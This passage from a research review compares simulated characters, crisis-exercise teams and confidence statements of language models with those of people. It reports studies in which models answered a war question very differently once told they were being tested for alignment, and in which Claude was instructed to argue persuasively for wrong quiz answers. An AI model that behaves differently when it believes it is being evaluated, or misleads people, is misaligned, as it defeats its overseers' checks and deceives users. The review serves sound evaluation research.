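GPT-4o declined the follow-up question far more often when both questions were in one conversation. After first saying that Shakespeare didn't know Beth Harmon, it declined 80.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% in separate runs. Han and colleagues caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous "No". The method may still be useful for building simulations because, like the list-first prompt, it puts the limit of the character's knowledge in the text the model uses to write its next answer.

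### Who knows what in a novel

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether characters answer questions within their knowledge and whether they decline the rest, since a character who refused every question would never overstep its knowledge but would be useless. The test used 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*. For 2,442 questions, the character could know the answer at that point in the story. For the other 1,944, the right choice was a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". For example, Inspector Lestrade shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made when Lestrade was absent, even though the deduction is correct.

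The benchmark combines the accuracy on answerable questions, $R$, with the accuracy on questions to refuse, $F$, in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{KBF} = \frac{2442+1944}{\dfrac{2442}{R}+\dfrac{1944}{F}}.$$

A system that always refuses gets 0, since it answers nothing correctly. All the methods used GPT-5-mini:

| Method | Answered correctly | Refused correctly | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
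| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Passages retrieved from the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |

Random guessing among five options would get 20% right on each half, so a profile alone did not help much. Giving the model passages from the book helped it answer, but it then almost always answered when it should have refused.

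ReverieMem, a system proposed by Tang and colleagues, stores first-person summaries of the scenes in which each character was present. It also stores facts, each with a list of the characters who could know it. When the model plays Lestrade, it can retrieve only his scenes and the facts available to him. If these don't support an answer, the model is prompted to say so in Lestrade's voice.

The comparison favours ReverieMem because its retrieval relied on labels for who could know each fact, and the same kind of judgement determined the correct answers. The other methods had no such labels. Tang and colleagues checked these judgements themselves, without independent annotators. When they assigned the labels at random, the share of correct refusals fell only to 77.2%, while the share of correct answers fell to 30.5%. This suggests that the model refuses mostly because it can't find the fact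 in its memory, and that accurate labels are needed mainly to keep it from refusing too often.

### Honest or acted ignorance

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train ignorance into a model. They fine-tuned a small Llama model separately for each of nine characters, using between 1,400 and 2,200 invented scenes from the character's life. Fewer than 100 of each character's scenes were "protective scenes", in which somebody kept asking about things the character couldn't know and the character reacted with confusion. The simulated Beethoven answered a request to write a sorting program in Python when trained without these scenes, but asked what the request meant when trained with them.

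Shao and colleagues describe the aim as forgetting, but the resulting agents as "pretending to be unaware". Their evidence consisted of interviews rated by GPT-3.5, so it can't show whether training removed the knowledge or only taught the model not to use it.

A model feigning a character's ignorance sometimes reveals knowledge the character should lack. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, found that GPT-3.5, playing Isaac Newton, denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time but still showed familiarity with her. They gave 21 models 990 questions with planted errors, some about things the character would know and others about things the character would not. No model caught more than 65% of either kind, and errors about the character's own life and work were harder to catch. A model playing Newton may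 therefore show ignorance of things he knew, as well as familiarity with things he could not have known. Zhang and colleagues improved detection by having the model recall related facts, check them against the character's Wikipedia page and criticise the question before answering.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on these activations to separate true statements from false ones. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas and tested false statements that each persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

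A prompt alone made the model identify itself as the character every time, but it changed the representation of truth very little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved the outdated beliefs only 0.05 towards true, and the model stood by them 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more intensive method, which trains a model on a written description of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, moved them by 0.12 and raised the rate to 62.3%.

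By this measure, a prompted character's beliefs are mostly acted, but heavier training begins to change the model's own beliefs as well. Even a prompted role had some internal effect, since the probe distinguished false claims the persona would accept from those it would reject. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect how coherent or likely a statement is, which could differ from belief. Their main results concern false beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about a character who claims not to know something.

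An "I don't know" spoken in role isn't necessarily dishonest. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) distinguishes assertions, which a speaker should believe, from acts such as reading aloud or teasing, which follow other rules. A line in a play is not an assertion, so an actor who speaks it isn't lying. But this defence only works if the audience recognises the performance. If a patient asks a simulated pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together, "I'm not certain" will sound like an assertion about the medicines. If the model would have given a clear warning outside the role, the performance has misled the patient.

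The user can't tell from the line itself whether a doubt belongs to the character or to the model. Whether the doubt tracks the model's internal confidence and whether the role's stereotype produced it are separate questions. The most direct check is to ask the same question again outside the role. Han and colleagues did this with questions on which models had recognised a boundary of the role but overstepped it by giving the right fact. Without the role, the models gave the right answer again between 64.4% and 99.5% of the time. For the minister, the user would get 20% in role and nearly 100% outside it, and could see which figure was the character's.

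The check wouldn't show whether hindsight had influenced the 20%. All the boundary experiments score specific facts, answers or choices, and none involves a probability estimate. If knowledge of the war raised the minister's reply from 20% to 60%, his answer still wouldn't mention a forbidden fact, so these tests wouldn't detect the change. Crises from after the model's training ended would give a cleaner test, because neither the model nor the minister could know how they turned out.

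## Simulated and human teams in crisis exercises

An invented crisis avoids hindsight, because it has no outcome for a model to remember. Researchers can also give people and models the same briefing and list of options, and compare what they do. In the exercises run so far, simulated teams seem to argue less than human ones. It is much harder to say whether they also have less doubt, because the researchers recorded what the players did and said but didn't ask how sure they were.

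### The Taiwan Strait wargame

In the 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, 214 experts with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed services or government formed 48 teams. Each team played deputy cabinet officials advising the President, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

In the first move, the teams set the rules for opening fire and decided how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed people aboard the Chinese vessels, and the teams had to plan a response. Across the two moves, the teams had 21 possible actions, ranging from holding fire at all costs to an invasion. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, so there are no correct answers against which to measure calibration.

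In the simulated games, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o read the briefing and a description of six players, wrote the players' discussion, and then filled in the team's choices. Each configuration covered 80 games. The share of teams choosing an action didn't differ significantly between simulated and human teams for 16 of the 21 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. But with only 48 human teams, this test can miss fairly large differences. If half the human teams chose an action, the simulated share would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

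Some teams read in the briefing that the weapon assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others read 95–99%. This difference had no significant effect on the choices of the human teams or of any model, though advisers might be expected to rely less on a less accurate weapon. On this point, the models didn't look less cautious than the experts.

Lamparth and colleagues also compared simulated teams whose players were all described as strict pacifists with teams whose players were all described as aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in either move with any of the three models. In the European survey, by contrast, a persona's profile determined too much of its answers. The survey profiles included values closely related to the questions, and each persona answered alone. In the wargame, one model wrote for six people at once after a long military briefing, which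 may have weakened the effect of their characters.

Human teams may also differ from one another more persistently than simulated teams do. Of the human teams that made an aggressive first move, 94% made an aggressive second move, compared with 65% of those that began with a de-escalatory one, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 14 points for GPT-4o (100% and 86%) and 26 points for GPT-4 (99% and 73%). The human figure of 65% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so this is only weak evidence that simulated teams are less varied.

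### Players who rarely disagree

Simulated and human teams differed more clearly in their discussions than in their choices. Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern they call "farcical harmony". In the transcripts they examined, each player spoke almost exactly once, usually to name a preferred option and argue for and against it. Players seldom responded to earlier remarks except to agree. In one GPT-3.5 game, they said they would return to some options later but never did. Stressing in the prompt that the players must discuss the options to reach an agreement made no difference.

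The researchers judged the transcripts by reading them and report no count of disagreements for either group. They noticed better discussions from GPT-4 and GPT-4o than from GPT-3.5, and expect more capable models to improve further. Some of the harmony among the simulated players may come from the set-up, since a single model wrote all six parts and no player could bring in a view or fact that the model didn't have.

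The discussion still affected which actions the models chose. When they didn't write one first, they chose fewer and less aggressive actions. Longer discussions made them less likely to choose passive options, such as holding fire at all costs. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggression, but GPT-4o tended to go beyond it.

Disagreement is also scarce when each participant has a separate role and nothing is at stake. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chatroom conversations held by eight models with two collections of human chats. The models used significantly fewer terms of disagreement and negation than people did. Their remarks were also more positive and more similar to one another, though less so for the reasoning models GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

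With hundreds of thousands of utterances, even a small difference in wording would be statistically significant. The human chats were casual conversations between paid crowd workers who had no decision to make, so they are a poor guide to how officials talk in a crisis. The models used more words such as "think" and "know", but counting these words together doesn't measure doubt, because "I think" usually softens a claim and "I know" strengthens it.

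Bian and colleagues suggest that preference training contributes to this agreeableness. In two datasets used for such training, the preferred replies were more positive in tone than the rejected ones. This evidence is only correlational, but the pattern resembles the reward models' bias toward high confidence scores. If both tendencies shape a model, its simulated advisers could be overconfident and too ready to agree with one another.

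In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants in group discussions had expected the language-model agents to challenge them, but reported that the agents seemed to agree with every opinion the humans raised, whatever persona the agents had.

### Replaying human discussions

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, made a closer comparison between human and simulated groups. The task was a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each member of 100 recorded human groups, Shao created an agent that started from the answer that person gave before the discussion. In the main experiment, the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode. A check with Qwen3-14B also found more full agreement among the agents than among the people.

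About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while almost every agent did. A silent member who keeps an old answer prevents full agreement, so Shao also looked at the 45 groups in which every person spoke. Full agreement was reached in 51.1% of these human groups, compared with 85.2% of their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. A separate comparison, based on the answers people actually submitted, gave gaps within half a percentage point of these. This check matters because Shao chose to restrict the groups after seeing the results, which would otherwise be a reason for suspicion.

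Simulated players can agree because they give way to one another or because copies of the same model reach the same answer independently. To separate these causes, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, the share of groups in full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement depended on the messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, and all the groups that still agreed had the correct answer. Either cause could have produced the harmony in the Taiwan wargame.

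Unanimity was also a poor sign that a group was right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, which made the familiar puzzle harder to recognise. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. If agreement is treated as a measure of confidence, these groups were badly overconfident.

Telling the chat-mode agents to stay in role helped somewhat, lowering full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%, but reminding them of their starting belief on every turn did not lower it further.

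The same method gave the opposite result in a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, where the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did. The test was small, with 20 people in five groups, but its question, like the Taiwan wargame, had no correct answer. The excess agreement of 34 to 44 points found on the card puzzle may therefore not apply to simulated crisis teams.

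### Newer models and student groups

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The human players were students at American universities, not experts, and took part in four exercises about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

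In the first round, the models chose exactly the same action as the students in 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of cases. In the second round, this fell to 16% to 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time, and the models may have done no better than chance in the second round.

In the study by Solopova and colleagues, the students learned and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. Under the published prompt, a model decides for every actor in both rounds in a single reply, so it apparently made its second-round choices without knowing those results. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people adapt differently as a crisis develops, but this difference in procedure is a simpler explanation. The model also takes the role of a think-tank analyst making everyone's decisions, which is quite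 different from playing one government under pressure.

To measure agreement within a whole set of players, Solopova and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the students included.

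The small drop understates the difference between models and students. Six models form 15 pairs, and adding the students creates only six more. If alpha were a simple average over pairs, the pairs of a model and the students would have an average of about

$$\frac{21\times 0.39 - 15\times 0.41}{6} \approx 0.34.$$

This rough estimate suggests that the models resembled one another more than they resembled the students. Each decision had only one student choice for comparison, so the estimate doesn't show that models disagree less than people do. Testing that would require several student groups in the same role. The models also disagreed with one another in the first round of the Taiwan exercise, choosing four different economic actions for the United States.

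"Risk calibration" in the paper's subtitle refers to how severe the chosen actions were, on a six-level scale from low to extreme, not to stated confidence. The models, like the students, chose more severe actions in the second round.

The study's nearest measure of doubt is its analysis of the models' explanations. GPT-4o labelled each explanation with one or two main lines of argument, called frames, and up to four secondary ones. "Risk and uncertainty" was the main frame in fewer than 10% of explanations. It was the most common secondary frame, at roughly 15% to 24% depending on the model, and Solopova and colleagues interpret this as frequent hedging or contingency planning.

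The label is too broad to support that interpretation, because it covers prevention, resilience and avoiding the worst outcome as well as incomplete information. A simulated minister who wrote "We will deploy drones to prevent any attack" could receive the label without expressing any doubt. GPT-4o gave a confidence score with each set of labels, but the score was for the labelling, not the decision. Solopova and colleagues report frames only for the models, so there is no human figure to compare with the 15% to 24%.

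### Firm answers that change between runs

Evidence from the same Taiwan scenario suggests that models are not always uniform. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, removed the list of actions and let five models write their own recommendations. They gave each model the same prompt 20 times and compared every pair of replies. They scored inconsistency as 1 minus BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, so identical replies score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

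To interpret the score, the researchers altered some ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign that two replies differed in substance. All five models exceeded this level, and the OpenAI models did so even at a low sampling temperature of 0.2. Rewording the briefing without changing its meaning also produced different recommendations at a temperature of zero.

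One pair of GPT-4 replies scored 0.73. Both involved the United Nations. One recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more military personnel to Taiwan for now. The other included a request for $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences, and allowed sailors to use flares and sound cannons against the militia vessels.

Lamparth and colleagues found harmony among the players in simulated teams, but the players can all agree in every game and still choose a different option from one game to the next. An official who reads only one transcript will see a confident team and will not know that another run would have recommended something else.

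Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may indicate low confidence, the reasoning behind measuring confidence by repeated sampling. This reasoning is less convincing for crises than for factual questions, because a crisis can have several reasonable responses. The models became more consistent when the prompt described a specific incident that needed a response, and Shrivastava and colleagues suspect this is because the incident left fewer sensible options. If so, the inconsistency score partly measures how open the question is. The study didn't have experts write free-form recommendations, so we can't tell whether people would have been more consistent.

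### Small changes to the prompt

A model's level of aggression is not fixed either. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version of the game ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
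|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, ordinary prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The prompts in the last two rows added an instruction of fewer than 50 words for the model to write down its private thoughts before acting. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model and made no comparison with humans, so their results show that a user can make a model less aggressive, but not that its decisions become more like an official's.

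Lower escalation doesn't imply more doubt, since a simulated leader can be completely certain that negotiation is right. Lowering the temperature makes simulated leaders calmer, but it also makes them more alike, which is less realistic. The nations' scores ranged from about 1 to 12 across runs at a temperature of 1.0, but only from about 1 to 5 at 0.01.

Current models are sensitive to wording too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models that they were leading a country and asked how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The prompt also stated whether the chance of success was low or high, and this affected most models' answers less when the sentence was added.

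Chupilkin's result matters for comparisons with people because a gap between human and simulated leaders could depend on whether the prompt sounds like a safety test. However, the study had no human participants, and a willingness of 20 doesn't mean 20% confidence.

### What actions reveal about doubt

None of these comparisons between people and models asked both for a probability, and a player's doubt is hard to infer from an action. Suppose an adviser puts the cost of firing first at 40, in some unit of harm. Holding fire costs nothing if the militia vessels back off and 100 if they attack. If the adviser thinks they will back off with probability $p$, holding fire is the better choice when

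$$100(1-p) < 40, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.6.$$

An adviser who is 65% sure and one who is 95% sure will both hold fire, so a simulated team could match the human team on every action and still be far too confident. Advisers who are equally sure can also act differently. If another adviser rates the harm of firing first at only 30, holding fire requires $p > 0.7$, and this adviser will open fire at 65%.

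A team's decision shows even less about uncertainty than an individual's, because a team of six may submit the same form whether its players all agree or split four to two. The team's dialogue gives some idea of the split, but a player may agree out of certainty, politeness or deference to the chair.

Payne's simulated nuclear leaders attached a confidence level to each forecast, but they played only against other models. Researchers comparing models with experts could have each player, human or simulated, privately write down the chance that the vessels will back off, both before and after the discussion. The first estimates would show how uncertain the players were and how much they disagreed, and comparing them with the second would show how far the discussion had brought their views together. These estimates could show whether models are more confident than experts, but not which are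 better calibrated, because an invented crisis has no real outcome to check them against.

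## Confidence and hedging of people and models on the same questions

Researchers have asked both people and models how sure they are of their answers to questions about trivia, sports results and medical scans. These questions have right answers, unlike questions about invented crises, so the studies let us measure how well calibrated people are instead of assuming a human standard.

A fair comparison of people and models has to use the same questions, because overconfidence depends on difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, credit the finding to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) and favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions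 get harder. Suppose a person gets 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right, while their confidence falls only from 85% to 65%. They are 10 points underconfident on the easy questions and 10 points overconfident on the hard ones, even though their confidence and accuracy have the same average.

### How models respond to difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models.

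Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. It gives the model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability:

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s).$$

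Here $k$ is the guess and $r$ is the permitted error in years. $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$ will live to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that a person of that sex who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. Each answer therefore has a known probability of being right, which researchers can compare with the model's stated confidence.

The models' stated confidence rose less than their accuracy as the allowed error grew. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With 20 years allowed, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

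The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row measures the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. Most models guessed nearly as well as possible, so their accuracy fell by about one point for each extra point of difficulty. A model would therefore score about 1 if its confidence stayed the same as difficulty rose, and about 0 if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

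The hard-easy effect is therefore not unique to people. But nobody gave LifeEval to people, so its results can't show whether people are more or less sensitive to difficulty than models. The reasoning models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, so people could do only slightly better on that measure. The probabilities in LifeEval may also be unusually easy for models to judge, since models may have seen the life tables in training.

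### Looking back on a poor performance

Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave people and models the same tasks in five studies, with samples of 109 to 502, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*. The tasks were to predict American football results and Academy Award winners, identify drawings in a game like Pictionary, and answer questions about trivia and university life. The models were ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, in the versions available over two years of data collection.

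Both people and models were overconfident, and they had similar success rates. The models' confidence was slightly more accurate than people's, both in its overall level and in separating right answers from wrong ones. People had an advantage only when the researchers asked participants afterwards how well they had done. Cash gives the example of a person who expects to get 18 questions right, gets 15, and then guesses that they got 16. The models, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to correct their estimates in this way, and sometimes became more overconfident.

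In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did.

People's correction of their estimates after finishing a task is the clearest human advantage in the direct comparisons, but "learning from failure" overstates it. The estimates concern the task just finished, so they don't show that people would start the next one with more realistic expectations. Participants who had just predicted a football match also couldn't yet know the result, so any correction on those tasks must have come from noticing how difficult the predictions were.

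The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may explain part of the models' failure. If a model's guesses are still in the conversation as its own replies, it may rate them more highly than somebody else's. Cash and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their study doesn't establish whether current reasoning models make the same mistake. The mistake would matter in a simulation even if the initial confidence were realistic, because a simulated contestant might do very badly on a quiz and finish more confident than before.

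### Radiologists and the choice not to answer

The strongest test against experts is RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, which compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each diagnosis comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" is also allowed. A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

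The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

The maximum works out at 10 points per case. A wrong diagnosis at full confidence loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose with a threshold of 50%, so it is better to say "I don't know" when the diagnosis is more likely to be wrong than right. If lower ratings reduce the possible gain and loss by the same proportion, a radiologist who is 60% sure would still score best on average by claiming full confidence. The index would then reward knowing when to answer but not reporting 60% confidence honestly, so it wouldn't be a proper scoring rule.

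The index also combines diagnostic skill with judgement about when to answer. Someone who claimed full confidence in every case would match the radiologists' score by being right about 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5's by being right about 69% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored at least 230 points less. This gap does not prove that its confidence was at fault. Turning a wrong diagnosis into a correct one at full confidence adds 20 points, so 12 cases, or 6% of the test, could account for the whole gap.

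The pattern of answers is better evidence that the models often failed to defer when they should have. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The developers report that several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Radiologists are therefore probably better than many models at judging when to defer, but how much better is unclear. The gap also varies by model, since Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was better than the others at selecting which cases to leave to a human.

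In the first version of the benchmark, released in September 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. If the best models now nearly match radiologists' accuracy, the remaining difference between them will depend increasingly on how each group handles cases it can't diagnose.

### How often people and models hedge

Outside tests like these, people rarely give a number with their answers, so hedges may be the only sign of doubt. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of people and models in the same role. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others chatted about each question with a persuader, which was either a paid participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions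 to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3.

The models were prompted to role-play a persuader, write casually and stay in character. The human persuaders were lay people, and there was a bonus for the most persuasive.

The human persuaders used roughly 40% more hedges per word than the models, while the models used more maximisers, such as "absolutely" and "completely". But Claude averaged 70 words per chat and DeepSeek 51, while people averaged 14. If the 40% difference applied equally to both models, they hedged more per chat than people did, with DeepSeek using about two and a half times as many hedges as a person and Claude about three and a half times as many.

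The word lists are also crude. The list of hedges came from research on academic writing and includes "about", "should" and "would", which often express no doubt. The list of maximisers leaves out "definitely", although Claude uses it repeatedly in the published examples.

These counts don't measure how unsure the persuaders were. On trivia questions, the researchers had told both people and models the correct answer. A persuader who wrote "maybe" was choosing a style of argument, or perhaps felt uncomfortable about misleading someone.

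When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. Persuaders who used more maximisers succeeded more often, but how often a persuader hedged did not predict success. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that humans were less persuasive because they hedged more.

The quiz takers also rated their own confidence from 0 to 100, which makes it possible to check lay people's calibration directly. For those who had a persuader, the accuracy below is the average for questions with truthful and deceptive advice, which were equally likely:

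| Quiz takers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 66.5% | 70.2% | −4 points |
| With a human persuader | 75.3% | 70.2% | +5 points |
| With Claude | 78.9% | 68.8% | +10 points |

People who worked alone were slightly underconfident, which fits the hard-easy effect because the quiz was fairly easy. Talking to a persuader made people more confident but no more accurate overall, and talking to Claude had the larger effect. A realistic simulation of a lay person would need to reproduce this change, since the same person can be underconfident alone and overconfident after a conversation.

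### Whether a hedge reflects the model's confidence

Even if a model hedged as often as people do, it might hedge in the wrong places. Tao and colleagues tested whether hedges appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. They used their program to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score. In one condition the models simply answered the question, and in another the prompt also told them to hedge when uncertain. Results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, included:

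| Model | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With the plain prompt, the wording of GPT-5's and Qwen's answers was almost no help in telling which were right. The instruction helped most models a great deal, so they had useful information about their own uncertainty that they didn't normally express. It barely helped GPT-5, although GPT-5's written percentages had an AUROC of 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages did no better than chance (0.49), but its hedges were informative. Part of the improvement from the instruction may have come from models abstaining, because the AUROC figures count "I don't know" as zero confidence.

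The scores rely on human raters' judgments of what each hedge means, and the raters often disagreed. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 expressions. After they removed ratings far from the typical value, only 1,622 expressions still had at least three ratings.

A model could also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If its "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence, for example, a reader who learned this could interpret it correctly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They sampled further answers to each question and defined the model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of those answers that didn't contradict it. For each hedge, they then averaged the internal confidence of the sentences that contained it.

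Within one set of questions, a model's internal confidence in a sentence differed from its average for sentences with the same hedge by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the averages came from a different set of questions, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A reader who has learned how confident a model is when it writes "perhaps" on one subject could therefore be misled on another.

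Different hedges also had similar meanings. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of the averages for different hedges with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.16 for GPT-5. If the mean was around 0.7, the standard deviation was about 0.11, no larger than the typical error of 0.11 for a single GPT-5 sentence within one set of questions. The hedges would then overlap so much that a reader would learn nearly the same thing from "probably" as from "perhaps".

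Most models' hedges had a fairly consistent rank order across subjects, largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most dependable information was whether a sentence contained a hedge. In a small Qwen model, however, the order stayed consistent without the unhedged sentences.

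Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made their hedges even harder to tell apart in all four models Liu and Cohan tested. The study had no human participants, and people's hedges are vague too, so these results don't show that models hedge more vaguely than people do.

### What people use hedges for

Ulmer and colleagues argue that people hedge to manage relationships and responsibility, as well as to report a probability. Precision may therefore be the wrong standard for human hedging. A person who says "I am sure that the deadline is tomorrow" accepts more of the blame if it isn't. Saying "I think" protects the speaker's credibility but sounds less persuasive at first. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite found that confident speakers lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedged held up better.

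People often give a round number when they don't know the exact value, and listeners understand it as approximate. In LifeEval, 91.4% of confidence ratings from chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models. A listener might take a round rating as a deliberate approximation when the model has only copied a human habit.

Speakers also hedge more about serious outcomes, and listeners allow for this. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. They may have assumed that the speaker was softening bad news.

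When a model's hedge sounds tactful or accountable, the listener may assume a motive that isn't there, because the model has no job or friendship to lose by being wrong. Ulmer and colleagues attribute models' expressions of doubt to training data, the conversation so far and training to be helpful. In their tests of five commercial models, the relation between these expressions and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed.

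Listeners seem to comply less with a model after it has been confidently wrong. In the persuasion experiment, some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. Compliance with human persuaders hardly changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after). Liu and colleagues suggest that people had learned to discount the model's arguments. The human persuaders hedged more often, which might explain the difference, but they also wrote less and repeated themselves less, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hedging.

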